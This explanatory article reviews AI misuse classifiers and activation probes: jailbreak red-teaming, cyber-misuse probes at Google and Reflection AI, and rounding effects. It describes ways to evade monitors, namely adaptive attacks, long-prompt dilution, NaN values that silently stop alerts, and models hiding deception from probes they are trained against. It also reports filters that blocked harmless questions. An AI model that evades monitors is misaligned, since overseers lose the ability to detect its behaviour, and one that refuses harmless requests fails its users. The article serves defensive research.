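In February 2026, Anthropic set a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after the company compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties that ran from April to September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated system outperformed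 the human participants in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours.

Automating the search for flaws should help Anthropic fix them before anyone exploits them. But a capable attacker could automate the search too, at least until Anthropic closed their account, so the 1,736 hours of human red-teaming now seem a weaker guarantee than they did in January.

A detector also has to be running to work, and measuring a probe's accuracy does not show whether it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

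False alarms became a more visible problem with Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 with unusually strict filters. For a short time, even the question "What is protein?" triggered them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes how Anthropic softened the effect by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Users with harmless questions still get an answer, but the notice gives attackers the kind of feedback that made self-assessment less effective when Anthropic used it for blocking.

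By September, the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 were producing fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 had at launch, and Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity in the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 still says that the model's cybersecurity filters would keep blocking some harmless work. The model had become better at hacking, so the company chose a wider safety margin while it worked to make the filters more robust and accurate.

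Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards rules that he wants governments to adopt.

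## Probes for cyber misuse at Google and in a 2026 real-time monitor

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, which few people have an innocent reason to request in detail. Cyber misuse is harder to separate from legitimate work because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. For example, someone who asks about flaws in a piece of code may well own it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts to the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the designs the team tested worked well on short prompts but missed almost every such request in very long ones.

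### From many scores to one decision

A probe gives every token a score, and the monitor has to turn those scores into one decision about the prompt. Suppose that tokens of ordinary text score −1, and that the monitor flags any prompt whose combined score is above zero. A short attack has five tokens, which score −1, −1, 4, 4 and −1. A long attack has the same five tokens and 95 ordinary ones. A harmless prompt has 100 tokens, one of which happens to score 3. Four ways of combining the scores give these results:

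| Rule | Short attack | Long attack | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1 | −0.9 | −0.96 |
| Learned weighting | 3.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highest average of five neighbouring tokens | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

In learned weighting, which Kantamneni and colleagues used in their attention probes, training determines how much each token counts. Here the high-scoring tokens get about 7.4 times the weight of the others. That is enough in a five-token prompt, but in the long attack 98 ordinary tokens outweigh the two that matter. Extra text can't lower the maximum score, but a single odd token sets off a false alarm, and a million-token prompt is much more likely to contain one than a short prompt is. The window rule requires several high scores close together, so in this example it is the only rule that gets all three prompts right.

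Kramár and colleagues chose a version of the window rule. Their probe reads one layer halfway through the model and passes each activation through a small neural network. It then averages over every run of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average.

### Changes between training and use

The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. The test prompts differed in several ways. The long ones contained whole code repositories, and the harmless long ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same inputs. The last row combines the errors, weighting a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare.

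| Error | Average | Moving average, then maximum | Learned weighting | Learned weighting, trained on long prompts | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
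| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Adaptive attacks missed | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Combined error | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Dilution explains the two failures on long attacks. Taking the maximum of a moving average, a method Google adopted from Anthropic's 2025 study, avoids dilution but flags far too much harmless text. It flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The window probe did well on both kinds of long prompt, although it was trained only on shorter text.

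Adding long prompts to the training set also helped. It cut the share of long attacks that learned weighting missed from 88% to 1.3%, and reduced the share of multi-turn attacks it missed. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such long prompts do not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The better combining rule brought most of the same benefit without that expense. The window probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, perhaps partly because only 41 of the training examples were attacks of this kind.

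The window probe caught nearly all the known jailbreaks and did better on them than Flash. It missed 42% in the adaptive test, where a language model disguised each request. This test is milder than its name suggests because the attacking model had one try per request and no feedback. Kramár and colleagues first gave the attacking model several rounds with feedback, but this worked no better than the same number of fresh tries. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

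They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design used a rule related to the maximum and had a combined error of 2.5%, about the same as the window probe. So several quite different designs reach roughly this error rate, but none solves the adaptive test.

### Pairing the probe with a language model

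The paper says in one passage that a probe beat all the language models, but in its results both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower combined errors than any probe. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

A cascade can have both advantages. Anthropic's layered classifiers for Claude never stop a reply on the probe's score alone, but Google's cascade trusts the probe at both extremes. It uses two thresholds:

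- below the lower one, the prompt passes
- above the upper one, the monitor flags it
- in between, Flash decides.

This had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Passing more than the best share to Flash made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that Flash misjudged. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

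Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. The error rates above come from test sets and could differ on live traffic.

### Finding the harmful part of a long session

Google's probes check only what users send. A model working as an agent also runs commands and edits files, and the harm may begin hours into a session that started innocently. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe that scores every token of such a session, including the model's reasoning and actions. The team built it at Reflection AI for the company's model Beam.

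The Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam, compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and uses the result to update a memory of 128 numbers. For each number in the memory, the update is

m_t = (1 − g_t) m_{t−1} + g_t c_t

Here c_t is new content and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1, both computed from the current token. A weighted sum of the memory gives the score. Anthropic's moving average has the same form, but with a fixed number in place of the gate. The gate lets the probe keep important content in memory while it processes routine text. If g_t is 0.01 for 100 tokens of program output, 37% of the old memory survives, compared with 0.003% at a fixed value of 0.1.

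The labels are as important as the design. Most earlier probes were trained on one label for a whole turn or conversation, which indicated that harm was present but not where. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. A second stage takes every passage through a fixed series of questions about what the company's cyber policy prohibits. If an answer is uncertain, this stage moves to a more specific question or follows both branches, and it labels the passage only if every branch leads to the same verdict. This produced about a million labelled passages from 52,387 sessions, which came from real use, outside vendors and an automated red-teaming system.

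To compare the two kinds of label, they trained otherwise identical probes on each and measured AUC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on passage labels scored about 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, compared with about 0.63 for probes trained on whole-session labels. The whole-session probes were better at identifying harmful sessions, but only by about 0.01. A developer who wants to suspend accounts could therefore use the cheaper whole-session labels, but one who wants to interrupt a session at the right moment would need passage labels.

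### How accurate it is, and on what

Alfano and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught 72.7% when it read the same passages as text. When the limit on flagged harmless sessions was lowered to 1%, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

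These gaps arise partly because the process that labelled the test passages also labelled the probe's training data. The probe learned from a million examples labelled this way, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage. On the simpler question of whether a session contained any harm, the two were close, at 94.1% and 92.6%. On isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a separate benchmark, the text classifiers did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

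The probe flagged 10.8% of passages labeled harmless, but nearly all of the flagged passages were in sessions that also contained harm. In wholly harmless sessions, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers read some of the flagged passages, and many looked harmful, so the labels may have missed some real cases.

They also tested the probe on recorded attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Of its 15,507 attacks on Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. They replayed the successful attacks, and the probe missed 87, or 0.56% of the original 15,507. This is a strong result against recorded attacks, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test was not adaptive. At least one successful attack got past the probe for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

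Running the probe takes a little extra computing power. With Beam on four GPUs (the chips that run such models) and 64 simultaneous users, putting the probe on a fifth GPU reduced the model's output by 0.6%, or by about 20% per GPU counting the extra chip. Having the probe share one of the original four GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Reflection AI has built the probe into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models.

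### From simulated to real environments

Much of the training data came from simulations in which a language model made up a computer's responses to the agent's commands. This takes fewer resources than building real systems to attack, but the made-up responses can contradict one another in long sessions. A probe might also learn quirks of the simulation.

On sessions where the commands really ran, a probe trained on simulated sessions did almost as well as one trained on real execution, scoring 0.892 against 0.903 on the same rescaled measure. That difference is small enough to be chance. In one case, changing the model that generated the training sessions made a larger difference. A probe trained on sessions from a DeepSeek model scored 0.897 on Beam's sessions, against 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own.

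The gap between simulated and real users was larger. A probe trained only on the red-teaming data scored 0.698 on sessions from real use and from vendors. Replacing part of the training data with such sessions raised the score to 0.836 and hardly lowered performance on the red-teaming sessions. Simulated users are a much poorer substitute for real ones than simulated computers, which seem adequate.

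All of these tests concern users who misuse a model. Alfano and colleagues write that robustness to models that try to evade monitoring "remains an open question", particularly if developers use the probe's scores in training.

### Rounding errors and fixed thresholds

A probe can classify the same text differently from one run to the next. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 each time, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. A server processes several requests at once, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the activations that the probe classifies.

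Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changes in batch size and number format affect the verdicts of 768 probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one batch size and number format, then ran it on activations from others. For probes that read the end of the prompt, about one verdict in 1,300 changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size alone altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

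Probes that read the model's reply were less consistent. By the twentieth token, 2.8% of classifications differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where both runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% where the tokens differed. Rounding occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. The probe therefore classifies different text in each run, which is a separate problem from the sensitivity of SAE readings to wording.

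These results suggest that a monitor that reads prompts can keep the same alarm threshold when the server configuration changes. Only verdicts with scores very close to the threshold changed, and about as many changed in each direction, so the overall alarm rate should hardly move. The verdict on a borderline prompt may still not be repeatable, which matters to anyone reviewing a disputed flag. For monitors that read replies, Khatri recommends generating text by a method that doesn't depend on batch size, running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions, or at least measuring how often verdicts change.

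The probes in this study detected sentiment and spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they have to keep false alarms very rare on harder material. The study also can't isolate the effect of hardware, because the two larger models ran on one type of GPU for 32-bit numbers and another for 16-bit ones. Comparisons on a single type of GPU led to the same conclusions.

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in a different 16-bit format, failed completely because the model's activations grew too large to represent. Most of the stored values became "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, such a value is never greater than a threshold, so a monitor that received one would raise no alert and show no sign of a fault. Monitoring software should check for invalid values and treat them as a failure.

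For a company that sets a threshold once and keeps it, changes in user traffic are a bigger concern than rounding on its servers, because they change the false positive rate much more. With the same thresholds, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, 2.5% in the red-teaming data and 6.9% in sessions from real use.

### Scores as a training signal

Companies also use probes to watch their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews activity, automated investigations and a human response. If a probe can detect bad behaviour, an obvious next step is to train the model to lower the probe's score:

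total loss = task loss + λ × probe score

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises a high probe score. Training can lower the score in two ways. Suppose an intention to deceive appears in the activation as (3, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. Training could remove the intention, giving (0, 0), or move it to the second number, giving (0, 3). The probe scores both as zero, so the penalty is the same. In the second case, the model is as deceptive as before, but its developers can no longer use the probe to detect the deception.

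Experiments in training models against monitors have had mixed results so far, as *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) recounts. Papadatos and Freedman reduced a model's tendency to flatter users by penalising a probe's score. Other models have learned to evade some of the monitors they were trained against. Cundy and Gleave found that the outcome of training models with lie detectors depended on details of the training setup. This sensitivity is the main reason for caution, because a setup that worked on one model may not work on the next.

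A developer can tell the two outcomes apart with a held-out monitor, a second probe that is kept out of the loss and compared with the first after training. In the example, a second probe that reads the other number would score 0 if the intention had gone and 3 if it had moved. This works only if the probes read different things. Two probes fitted to the same layer with the same examples may well pick nearly the same direction, and then a change that hides the behaviour from one hides it from both. A held-out monitor also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. If they train twenty versions and release the one with the lowest held-out score, they have selected for a low score on that monitor too and need a new one.

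Developers can also retrain the probe after each stage of training by collecting new activations, labeling them by what the model did, and fitting the probe again. If the model now represents the information differently but a simple probe can still detect it, the new probe will find it. The labels can't come from the old probe, or the new one will have the same blind spots. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* presents retraining and a diverse set of probes as ways to keep simple linear probes useful. It also discusses work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models could learn to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes using learned weighting or a maximum resisted evasion.

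Developers can also leave the probe out of the loss and use it only to monitor training. Alfano and colleagues want to try both uses. Monitoring puts much less pressure on the model to evade the probe, but some of that pressure returns if developers change the training each time the probe flags something and keep whichever change stops the flags.
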